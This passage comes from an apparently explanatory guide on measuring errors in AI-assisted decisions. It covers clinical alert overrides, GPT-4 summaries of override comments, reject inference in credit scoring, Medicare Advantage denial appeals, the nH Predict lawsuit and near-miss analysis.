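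Much of the problem came from the software's design. It searched for interacting drugs within seven days on either side of a new prescription, even if the patient would never take them together. Almost half of the alerts concerned two blood thinners, and the usual explanation was that one had replaced the other. The pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of these overrides and found both drugs still prescribed in 88. Doctors accepted the pharmacists' recommendations in all 88 cases. About one in a hundred of these overrides therefore involved a real problem, and switching off the alert would have meant missing those cases.

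Intervention rates also varied by drug, which the average doesn't show. Pharmacists intervened in 12.6% of the reviewed overrides that combined certain statins with certain antibiotics, over ten times the rate for the blood thinners.

The 3.2% also calls for some caution because the pharmacists could read the doctor's reason before judging the override, and they reviewed fewer than half of all overrides. Van De Sijpe and colleagues counted recommendations rather than injuries. The figure also depends on this hospital's poorly targeted alerts, and better-targeted alerts would produce fewer easily justified overrides. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2%, the same as in Leuven, to more than 90%.

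### The reasons people give

When doctors are asked why they overrode an alert, many of their answers don't address whether the alert was right. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of one hospital, the most common reason was that the doctor would monitor the patient (33.0%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27.1%) and a statement that the patient had tolerated the drug combination before (25.7%).

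A clinician who overrides an alert with the reason "will monitor" isn't disputing the alert, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that this reason gave them little insight. It is still useful because the hospital can check whether anyone ordered the promised test. Leuven's pharmacists made a similar check for pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. They intervened in 146 of 3,959 overrides because the patient's heart tracing was abnormal or nobody had recorded one while the patient was on both drugs.

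Some override records don't explain the override. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors chose no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which restates the event. They typed 13,461 comments, of which 68% were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

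A clinician may also override an alert without disagreeing with it, either to act later or to leave the action to someone else. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, in 283 cases because they planned to measure the pressure again. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that clinicians used some override reasons to pass responsibility to another person, who often couldn't see them. For example, a doctor might write "pharmacy to check dose" in a field that no pharmacist ever opens, so nobody acts on the alert.

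### Finding faulty alerts in the comments

Wright and colleagues also found many reasons stating that the alert was inaccurate. These are the most useful for finding faults, because someone can check the complaint against the patient's record and the alert's rule.

Before Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee took up this work, a team at Partners HealthCare in Boston used override comments to find faulty alert rules. The team (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, *Cranky comments*) started with 282 rules and kept the 120 that had at least ten comments. For each rule, one researcher checked up to 50 comments against patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second reviewed the findings. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as improvable, so the comments had exposed faults in more than a quarter of all the rules. The bar was low, since a single misfire was enough to class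 a rule as broken, but some faults were large. One alert warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled blood sample) instead of a number. Fixing it cut the alert from 977 firings a week to 474.

Aaron and colleagues then tested three ways of choosing which rules to investigate first. A random choice of 20 rules would have contained about 12 faulty ones. Ranking by how often people commented found 8, a list of words and punctuation that suggested annoyance found 16, and a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled comments found 17. The tone of the comments was a better guide than their number. The classifier took much more work to find one more faulty rule than the word list, and the hospital decided to have staff read every comment daily instead.

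Vanderbilt used override comments in a wider clean-up of alerts called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes a ten-step review of each alert. Volunteers, many of them clinicians trained to modify the records system, examined the rule, its firing data and its history. To understand the user's side, they read override comments, sampled cases or wrote to the people who received the alert most. After checking the clinical evidence and consulting colleagues, they changed the alert, tested it and watched the results. Two three-month rounds covered 84 alerts, and weekly firings across the hospital fell by 15.43% from 488,425. The study compared alert counts before and after, so it shows that interruptions fell but not whether patients were safer.

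Vanderbilt's staff had 85,886 comments in a single year, more than they could comfortably read. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, could summarise the comments. They chose eight alerts with 3,919 comments, using at most 500 per alert. Two physicians independently read all the comments and wrote a summary for each alert, and GPT-4 wrote a third. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

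| Quality | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Usefulness | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Only the difference in completeness met Liu and colleagues' threshold for statistical significance. One alert recommended treatment to prevent blood clots, and several clinicians had overridden it because the patient was "ambulatory", meaning up and walking. GPT-4 reported this reason, but one physician omitted it and the other misread "ambulatory" to mean an outpatient. The experts found no invented content in GPT-4's summaries. Liu and colleagues estimated that processing 195 alerts with a newer version would cost $8.17.

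GPT-4's summaries were sometimes too vague to help, however. It gave "specific medical circumstances" as a reason for one alert, while a physician's summary of another identified an inaccurate time check, which a technician could fix. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts. Summarising by theme may also leave out a single precise complaint that could expose a broken rule. A hospital using this method should have the model link each theme to the original comments and list separately any comment that alleges a specific fault.

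### When people accept wrong advice

Two studies in Kenya suggest roughly how often clinicians accept wrong advice in ordinary work. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, added a button to its medical records software that sent the patient's details, without the name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returned advice. Its clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, could use the advice or ignore it.

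Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from mid-2024. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. The clinician appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in 48. Clinicians therefore appeared to adopt 58% of the harmful recommendations at least in part, although they changed their notes because of the AI in only 38% of all the consultations. This doesn't show that they preferred bad advice, because nearly half of the harmful recommendations involved an unsuitable drug, which may be easier to add to a plan than a new diagnosis. The physicians inferred adoption from the final notes, and follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

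The opposite error was common in a later trial at the same clinics, in which the advice appeared automatically. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert panel assessed 1,000 outputs that came with the system's most serious warning. The panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their decision unjustified in 716.

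These totals set a minimum for how often clinicians wrongly set aside sound advice. Even if the 716 included all 82 lower-rated outputs and all 195 cases in which the clinician fully followed the advice, 439 cases would remain in which a clinician ignored sound advice or followed only part of it, without good reason in the panel's view. An analyst with only the log would see staff resisting the AI and might conclude that the AI was poor. The panel's view is also open to question, because the trial found no significant difference in treatment failure between patients whose clinicians had the AI and those whose clinicians did not.

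### Overrides around a lender's cutoff

Experts can judge a medical consultation from its notes, but a loan officer's decision is harder to judge until the lender sees whether the borrower repays. Lenders that use a credit score usually approve applicants above a cutoff and refuse those below it. A *low-side override* approves someone below the cutoff, and a *high-side override* refuses someone above it. The lender tracks each type as a share of the applicants on that side of the cutoff, and then follows how the low-side loans perform.

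Suppose 4,000 applicants fall below the cutoff in a year and loan officers approve 200 of them. After two years, 18 of the 200, or 9%, have defaulted. The score had predicted 12% for applicants like these, while ordinary approvals just above the cutoff defaulted at 6% over the same period. The officers seem to have picked better applicants than the score could, though still riskier ones than the weakest ordinary approvals.

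With only 200 loans, neither conclusion is secure. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100, runs from roughly 5% to 14%, which includes both 6% and 12%. The lender could combine several years of overrides, provided it compares loans of the same age and type. It could then separate them by reason, since approvals based on proven savings may perform differently from those based on a long relationship.

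Even a very good result would not justify lowering the cutoff for everyone. The officers chose 200 people out of 4,000, probably for reasons not reflected in the score, and those reasons may not apply to the other 3,800. It might be better to add the missing information to the model.

High-side overrides produce no repayment record because the loan is never made. The lender can still check whether the officer's reason was sound at the time, whether these refusals fall more heavily on one group of applicants, and whether most of them come from one branch.

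### Estimating the errors that staff accepted

The hypothetical insurer can't wait years, and its log shows nothing unusual about the 40 wrong recommendations that staff accepted, so it has to check outputs that nobody questioned. It draws 200 of the 900 accepted recommendations at random for blind review by an experienced assessor. The assessor sees the claim file as it stood at the time of the original decision and decides the claim before seeing the AI output. The insurer also mixes in some overridden cases so that the assessor can't guess what a colleague did and just agree.

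If the accepted outputs contain 40 errors, the sample should contain about 9:

200 × 40 ÷ 900 = 8.9

In practice the insurer starts from the 9 and works backwards:

9 ÷ 200 × 900 = 40.5

The best estimate is that staff accepted about 40 wrong outputs. Adding the 40 wrong outputs they overrode gives about 80 errors in 1,000 outputs, twice the number found from the log alone.

A different sample of 200 cases would give a different estimate. Most samples would contain between 4 and 14 errors, giving estimates from 18 to 63. Because the assessor found 9, the insurer can report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 75 accepted errors, which means its staff may have caught between one-third and two-thirds of all errors. The interval is wide, but it shows that the log is missing a substantial number of errors. If the assessor had found none in the sample, there could still have been about 13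 among the 900.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. The insurer could review 200 a month for four months and combine the results, as long as the model and the way staff work don't change much. It could also take extra cases from recommendations that staff accepted within seconds, which may contain more errors to learn from. It would then have to make separate estimates for quick and slow acceptances and add them, or the extra cases would inflate the total.

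The assessor's own mistakes can distort the estimate more than chance in which outputs are sampled. About 191 of the 200 outputs are right. If the assessor wrongly faults one in twenty of these, the error count rises by almost 10 and the estimate roughly doubles. A second assessor should therefore examine every case the first faults. This won't recover errors the first assessor missed, so it's also worth having both judge a few dozen of the same cases independently. Neither can detect an error that depends on a fact missing from the file.

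### Sorting the overrides

The insurer also needs to know the reasons for its 100 overrides, and a standard list is a reasonable place to start. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024), a report for AHRQ on patient-centred decision support, draws on 30 articles and on 150 reasons from six organisations. It sorts override reasons into six groups: the advice doesn't apply to the patient, it arrives in the wrong context, the evidence behind it is doubtful, the likely health outcome is a concern, the patient wants something else, or the action is impractical.

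A list like this makes hospitals easier to compare, but it covers only reasons that people are willing to state. Nobody ticks "habit" or "I misread the policy". To find those, an assessor has to judge the case before reading the reason. The following order works for claims, loans and clinical advice:

1. Hide the AI output, the staff member's action and reason, and the later outcome. The assessor decides the case from the full file as it stood that day.
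2. Reveal the AI output and the frozen input. If the output was wrong and the input contained what the system needed, the override goes under *model error*. If the input lacked an important fact, it goes under *missing context*.
3. If the output looks right, reveal the staff member's reason. It may supply a fact from outside the file, such as a telephone call from the customer. If someone can confirm the fact and it changes the answer, this is missing context too.
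4. If the facts support the output but the firm's rules allowed this person to depart from it, the override is a *policy exception*. A patient's informed refusal of sound advice also belongs here.
5. The remaining overrides changed a sound output without good grounds. Look at how the same person handled similar outputs. If they reject nearly all of them within seconds, class the override as *habit*. If they normally discriminate between good and bad outputs, class it as *reviewer error*, meaning that the person reviewing the output made a mistake.

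For the insurer's 100 overrides, the result might look like this:

| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 25 | The system applied an exclusion that the policy doesn't contain. |
| Missing context | 15 | The customer had sent the plumber's report to another department. |
| Policy exception | 20 | A manager paid a small claim out of goodwill, within their authority. |
| Habit | 25 | An adjuster rejected every fraud warning that afternoon, most of them within three seconds. |
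| Reviewer error | 15 | An adjuster relied on last year's policy wording. |

The first two categories make up the 40 wrong outputs, and only the 25 model errors require a better model. If the insurer retrained the system to agree with all 100 overrides, the system would also learn the adjusters' habits and mistakes.

An alert may be correct but reach someone who can't yet act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified home medicines that fires when a doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished. This case fits best under missing context, because the system didn't take account of how far the work had got. The assessor also needs an "unclear" category for records with too little detail to classify, since forcing a choice would make the figures for the other categories look more certain than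 they are.

Habit is the hardest category to measure, because someone who rejects everything will sometimes be right. If an adjuster dismisses a false fraud warning without reading it, the override is correct and will be classified as model error in step 2. The insurer should therefore track speed and rejection rates separately for each type of output. It should also be slow to blame the adjuster. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss real warnings. If most people who receive an alert reject it within seconds, the insurer should investigate the alert first.

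## Learning from rejected applications and denied claims

A bank can find out whether an applicant will repay a loan only by making the loan. This is an example of *selective labels*, the problem that an organisation knows the true outcome, or label, only for the cases it decided one way. Researchers in credit scoring usually call it sampling bias.

A file of refusals records the bank's past judgement. Suppose the bank trains a check on AI-recommended approvals to flag anyone who resembles the people it used to refuse. If its loan officers turned away nearly everyone who had recently changed jobs, the check will flag recent job-changers too, whether or not they are bad risks. Testing the check on more of the bank's old refusals won't reveal the fault. The check might match 95% of them and look excellent just because it has learned the officers' habit.

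Some refusals rest on facts that don't depend on whether the applicant would have repaid, such as a forged payslip or a signature missing from the file. The bank can use these refusals as examples of bad applications straight away. A refusal based on a prediction, such as "too risky", is different because only an outcome could show whether the prediction was right.

### How little the accepted loans show

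Take an invented bank with 10,000 applicants. It accepts 6,000, of whom 240 default, a rate of 4%. The bank would like to know the rate for all 10,000, since any new scoring model will have to judge all of them. The 4,000 refused applicants might all have repaid, or they might all have defaulted:

lowest possible rate: 240 ÷ 10,000 = 2.4%

highest possible rate: (240 + 4,000) ÷ 10,000 = 42.4%

Both extremes are implausible, but even with more data on the accepted loans, the bank can't narrow the range without assuming something about the people it refused.

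Now suppose the bank picks 200 of the 4,000 refused applicants by lot and lends to them on its ordinary terms. Thirty default, which is 15%. At that rate, 600 of the 4,000 would have defaulted, and the estimate for the whole group becomes:

(240 + 600) ÷ 10,000 = 8.4%

With only 200 loans, the 95% confidence interval for the refused applicants runs from about 10% to 20%. That puts the whole group between about 6.4% and 10.4%, a range of four percentage points, compared with 40 without those loans.

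The bank may have been right to refuse the applicants in this sample, even though 85% of them repaid. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $600, the bank breaks even when one borrower in seven defaults, or about 14%. At the sample's 15% default rate, it would lose an average of $5 per loan. The bank wants to know which of these applicants it could safely accept, but 30 defaults are too few to show that in much detail.

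### Filling in the missing outcomes

Random lending costs money, so lenders have looked for cheaper remedies. Whether these work depends on why the bank refused people. Statisticians call outcomes *missing at random* if the decision depended only on information that is still in the file:

P(accepted | file, outcome) = P(accepted | file)

Outcomes are *missing at random* if, among people with identical files, the bank was no more likely to accept those who would have repaid. The decision itself need not be random. Outcomes are *missing not at random* if something outside the file affected the decision and is also related to repayment. Overrides by staff are a common cause. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manual refusal because of a court judgment that the model's inputs don't include. A new privacy rule can have the same effect by removing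 a field that an older model used. A bank usually can't tell which situation it is in, because it would need the missing outcomes to check.

*Reweighting* uses accepted borrowers to stand in for refused applicants who resemble them. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants have strong files and half have weak ones. The bank accepted 4,800 of the strong applicants, of whom 2% defaulted, and 1,200 of the weak ones, of whom 12% defaulted. Each accepted weak applicant then counts about four times, and the estimate for everyone is:

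(5,000 × 2% + 5,000 × 12%) ÷ 10,000 = 7.0%

This is closer to the truth than 4%, but lower than the 8.4% from the random sample. The difference could be due to chance, or loan officers may have picked the better of the weak applicants for reasons outside the file, as they may do with low-side overrides. Reweighting assumes that outcomes are missing at random. It also needs some accepted applicants of every kind, so it can't estimate outcomes for applicants with scores below 500 if the bank has never lent to any.

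*Reject inference* means assigning outcomes to refused applicants and then training a model on those outcomes as if they were real. The crudest method labels every refusal as a default, which for the invented bank means choosing 42.4%. Hard cutoff augmentation scores refused applicants with a model trained on accepted loans and labels those above a set risk as defaults. It assumes that patterns among accepted borrowers also hold among refused applicants. Parcelling sorts refused applicants into score bands and assigns defaults in each band at a rate the analyst chooses, usually higher than the rate among accepted borrowers with similar scores. This can work even when outcomes are not missing at random, but only if the analyst guesses the increase correctly. Heckman models, which come from economics, are designed for outcomes that are not missing at random. They estimate the acceptance decision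 and the outcome together, and their classic form assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution.

A bank can get real outcomes for some of the applicants it refused, because some borrow elsewhere and a credit bureau may record whether they repaid. The bank then has to assume that the other loan was comparable to the one it refused, although it may have been smaller, more expensive or secured on a car. Because other lenders also select their borrowers, these records leave out applicants whom everyone refused, who are probably the riskiest.

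*Accepting a random sample* of applicants who would otherwise be rejected requires the fewest assumptions. The selection must be random, the terms must match those of ordinary loans, and no officer may quietly remove the worst cases. This method will also leave some of the people chosen with debts they can't repay. A bank should exclude anyone for whom the loan would be unlawful or plainly unaffordable, though its estimate will then cover only the remaining applicants.

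### A lender that approved people by lot

Few researchers have had a random sample to compare these remedies on. Kozodoi and colleagues had one from Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain and employed three of the five authors at the time. The data covered 39,579 accepted applicants, 18,047 refused ones and 1,967 whom Monedo had approved at random. The random group included both people Monedo would normally have accepted and people it would have refused. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was in arrears for at least three months in a row.

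Of the ordinary accepted loans, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the 1,967 loans in the random group. This made the sample expensive. At the average loan of $375 that Kozodoi and colleagues use in their profit calculations, Monedo lent just under half a million dollars to the about 1,300 borrowers whose loans went bad, though it presumably recovered some of it.

One experiment tested whether a lender can tell how good a model is before using it. The researchers trained a model on accepted loans, estimated its performance in several ways and compared each estimate with the model's actual performance on the random group. One measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Estimates based on accepted loans alone were typically off by 0.123. Reweighting did not improve on this, with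 a typical error of 0.128, while the researchers' own method had a typical error of 0.011.

Bayesian evaluation keeps the real outcomes of accepted loans and randomly assigns each refused applicant an outcome, using the default risk estimated by an earlier score. Someone with a 70% estimated risk will default in about 70% of the draws. The method measures the model's performance on all applicants and repeats the process until the average settles. The earlier scores are themselves products of selective labels, but in simulations even badly corrupted scores gave better estimates than leaving out the refused applicants. In the same simulations, the usual test predicted a bad rate of about 1.4% among the applicants a model would accept, while the true rate was 21%.

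A second experiment compared ways of training the model itself. The last column of the table shows what share of loans would have been bad if the lender had accepted only the applicants the model ranked safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
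| Label them by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman model (two-step) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every refusal as bad did worst, even though most of the labels were probably right. Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If 39% of those loans went bad, and 66% would have gone bad across all applicants, the rate among refused applicants must have been between 73% and 84%. This calculation is rough because the groups may not be fully comparable. But it suggests that labels that are right about three times in four can still produce a poor model when all the errors are about applicants the old system refused. A check trained on raw refusals would have the same weakness.

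The best result came from the researchers' own form of reject inference, bias-aware self-learning. It works in rounds:

1. It discards the refused applicants who are least like accepted borrowers, because any guess about them would be unreliable, and those who are most like them, because they add little.
2. A simple model labels a random portion of the remainder, but only where its prediction is most confident, and it adds more bad labels than good ones.
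3. A stronger model trains on the accepted loans plus these new cases.
4. Bayesian evaluation scores the result, and the process stops when the score no longer improves.

This would mean about 177 fewer bad loans for every 10,000 accepted than leaving the refused applicants out. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper by largely the same team, reported a gain of 60 per 10,000 from a simpler version. In that paper, labelling every refused applicant as bad gave better results than leaving them out when the tests covered only accepted applicants, but worse results on the unbiased sample. A lender without such a sample could easily have adopted the wrong method because its test results supported it.

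### Is reject inference worth doing?

The main objection to reject inference is that it creates no new information. A model trained on accepted loans that then labels the refused applicants is being taught its own opinions, including the mistaken ones. If outcomes are missing at random, a model such as logistic regression doesn't need the extra labels in the first place. If they aren't, the labels are most likely to be wrong where they matter most. The doubt is an old one. Hand and Henley called a paper of 1993 *Can reject inference ever work?*

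Kozodoi and colleagues accept much of this, but argue that a lender should label only a few carefully chosen rejected applicants. In their simulations, attempts to remove all the bias added so much noise that predictions got worse. They still describe reject inference as a hard problem with only modest potential.

Even this modest gain depends on the lender's circumstances. In the simulations, self-learning helped when the lender accepted fewer than about 20% of applicants, though that threshold depends on how many applicants are good risks. When staff overrode more than about a fifth of the model's decisions, a Heckman model did better. But where overrides were rare, the Heckman model could perform very badly, so it isn't a safe default for a bank that doesn't know why its outcomes are missing. Monedo also held 2,409 items of data on each application and had a very high rate of bad loans,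 so a mortgage lender with a dozen fields and few defaults should expect a smaller gain.

Better testing seems to raise profit more than better training. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that training with self-learning adds up to 2.07 cents of profit per dollar lent, while using Bayesian evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept adds up to 5.67 cents. They also put the second gain at $29.27 on a $375 loan, which is almost 8 cents per dollar and exceeds their own maximum, so the exact amount is doubtful. A lender with time for only one should still start with testing. This requires keeping the files of refused applicants, which raises a privacy problem because those people never became customers.

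### What an appeal adds

An insurer has one advantage over a lender: denied customers can appeal, and a successful appeal gives the insurer a second judgement on the same case. Only customers who appeal can provide these labels, so they are still a selective sample of denied claims.

The best public figures are for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for those over 65. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials,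 and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. These figures cover all decisions, whether or not AI played a part.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer but less detailed figures. In 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the standard denials that people appealed. Insurers must publish percentages but not the underlying counts, so readers can't calculate from these reports how many denials were not appealed. The fall in the reversal rate from 81% to 67% may not be a real change, because the two sets of figures cover different insurers and requests.

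It is tempting to read the 2024 reversal rate as proof that four denials in five were wrong. Consider 1,000 denials with the same rates. People appeal 115 of them and the insurer reverses 93. Assume for the moment that every reversed denial was wrong and that every denial the insurer upheld was right. The error rate then depends on the 885 that nobody appealed:

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate of all denials |
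|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 9.3% |
| 5% | 137 | 13.7% |
| 50% | 536 | 53.6% |
| All | 978 | 97.8% |

The reversal rate is 81% in every row. It equals the overall error rate only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, and there is little reason to assume they were. People with strong cases and helpful doctors are probably more likely to appeal, in which case 81% would overstate the overall error rate. But a very ill patient may abandon a good case, so the insurer can't assume that patients who don't appeal agree with the denial.

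Even the 9.3% may be too high as a minimum, because a reversal doesn't prove that the denial was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that arrived with the appeal, as in the case of the burst pipe. Insurers may also have reasons to reverse a denial regardless of its merits. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that being overruled by that reviewer counts against the plan's public star rating. Medicaid managed care plans and Affordable Care Act marketplace plans have no automatic outside review, and in 2025 the Medicaid plans reversed only 47% of appealed denials and the marketplace plans only 43%. These lower rates are consistent with Medicare Advantage insurers reversing denials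 to avoid outside review, but they don't establish it, since the three markets differ in many other ways.

### What a random sample of denials found

Federal inspectors have tried the equivalent of random lending on health insurance denials. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) examined a stratified random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some. The inspectors estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. A simple random sample of this size would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 18%.

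The same office had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. That figure covers a different period and includes denied payments, but these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 75% and 13%. Most of the gap probably comes from who appeals and why insurers reverse denials.

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million authorization requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If the 13% rate of wrong denials also applied that year, about 195,000 of the denied requests met the rules. Appeals would then have corrected fewer than half of the errors, even if every reversal was correct.

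Any insurer can copy this method by having an assessor review denied claims from the file. This costs much less than making risky loans because the insurer doesn't have to pay the claims. The result is still an opinion about whether the denial followed the rules, and it can't show whether a treatment would have helped a patient who never had it.

The inspectors returned to the subject in HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. These facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. KFF sets the results beside those of a companion report on two more intensive kinds of care. Multiplying the appeal rate by the reversal rate gives the share of *all* denials that insurers reversed:

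| Type of care | Denials that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The share of appeals that succeeded was more than twice as high for skilled nursing as for either of the other two. The share of all denials that were reversed differed by only four percentage points across the three. The true error rates could still be far apart because, depending on the row, 64% to 82% of denials were never appealed.

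The inspectors sensibly concluded from the 95% that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and that the unappealed denials were a cause for concern. They did not call the figure an error rate. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the reports ignored the context of the denials, including missing documents, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Missing documents could explain many reversals, but in that case insurers might have avoided a good number of the denials by requesting them.

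### The "90% error rate" in the nH Predict lawsuit

The most widely quoted error rate for an AI system in insurance has the same problem. In November 2023, the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

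The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth relied on a model it knew "has a 90% error rate" (quoted in Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that this figure is the share of *challenged* denials that were reversed, and that by the plaintiffs' account only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 90% figure would be the same whether nearly all or almost none of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

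The figure also counts a reversed denial as a mistake by the model. But nH Predict produces a number of days, so its error would be the difference between that number and the days of care the patient needed. A denial can also be wrong because a document is missing or a reviewer misapplies a rule. Lokken's own case shows that reversals are a poor measure of error. In its latest answer to the complaint, UnitedHealth accepts that appeals were made for him and that it did not cover his care after the denial. Counting only reversals as errors would apparently classify that denial as correct, even though it is at the centre of the lawsuit.

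In the inspectors' 2026 report, insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, but this does not confirm the allegation. The figure covers requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, while Lokken's dispute was about when to stop paying for care that had already begun. It also includes all of naviHealth's appealed admission denials, regardless of nH Predict's role in them.

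Another allegation could matter more for testing such a tool. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If a patient goes home because coverage stops on the predicted day, the recorded stay will match the prediction exactly. The model will look accurate, and a later version trained on those records will learn that such patients need no more care than they received. To find the error, someone would have to follow the patients after discharge or have doctors assess how long they should have stayed.

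UnitedHealth denies the central allegations. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs' own cases, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. On 9 March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the plaintiffs got all or part of what they requested in six of seven categories.

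The case had not reached trial by autumn 2026. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) stated that the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs did not yet have permission to sue on behalf of other patients.

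A blind review of a random sample of nH Predict denials, including those that were never appealed, could provide a real error rate. The court may never need one, because the two surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions. The model's accuracy doesn't determine whether UnitedHealth kept that promise.

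## Analysing near misses and writing postmortems

An insurer can review a random sample of denials to estimate how often they are wrong, but it must investigate individual errors to learn how they got through. Aviation and medicine have long investigated human mistakes this way. Much of their method also works for AI, but investigators need some evidence that older investigations never had to collect.

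### Taking an event apart

Suppose a doctor on a hospital ward asks for 5 mg of morphine. An AI note-taker writes 50 mg, the doctor signs the draft order, and a nurse notices the mistake at the bedside. An investigator can divide the event into five parts:

| Part | In this case |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Morphine can stop a patient's breathing at high doses. |
| Error | The note-taker wrote 50 mg when the doctor had said 5 mg. |
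| Barriers that failed | The doctor signed the draft after four seconds. The ordering software accepted it because nobody had set an upper limit for morphine. |
| Barrier that held | The nurse questioned the dose before giving it. |
| Harm that could have followed | The patient stops breathing and may die. |

A barrier is anything that could stop an error before it causes harm, such as a person, a rule or a piece of software. A check on AI outputs is one kind of barrier.

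An investigator who looks only at the error will probably just complain to the vendor. The hospital can fix the failed barriers itself, and each needs a different remedy. The doctor's review didn't catch the error, perhaps because the drafts are usually right. This drug had no dose limit, and others may lack one too.

The breakdown also shows how close the patient came to harm. The nurse was the last barrier. If the ordering software had blocked the error, the nurse would still have been a backup.

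### Stopped by design or stopped by luck

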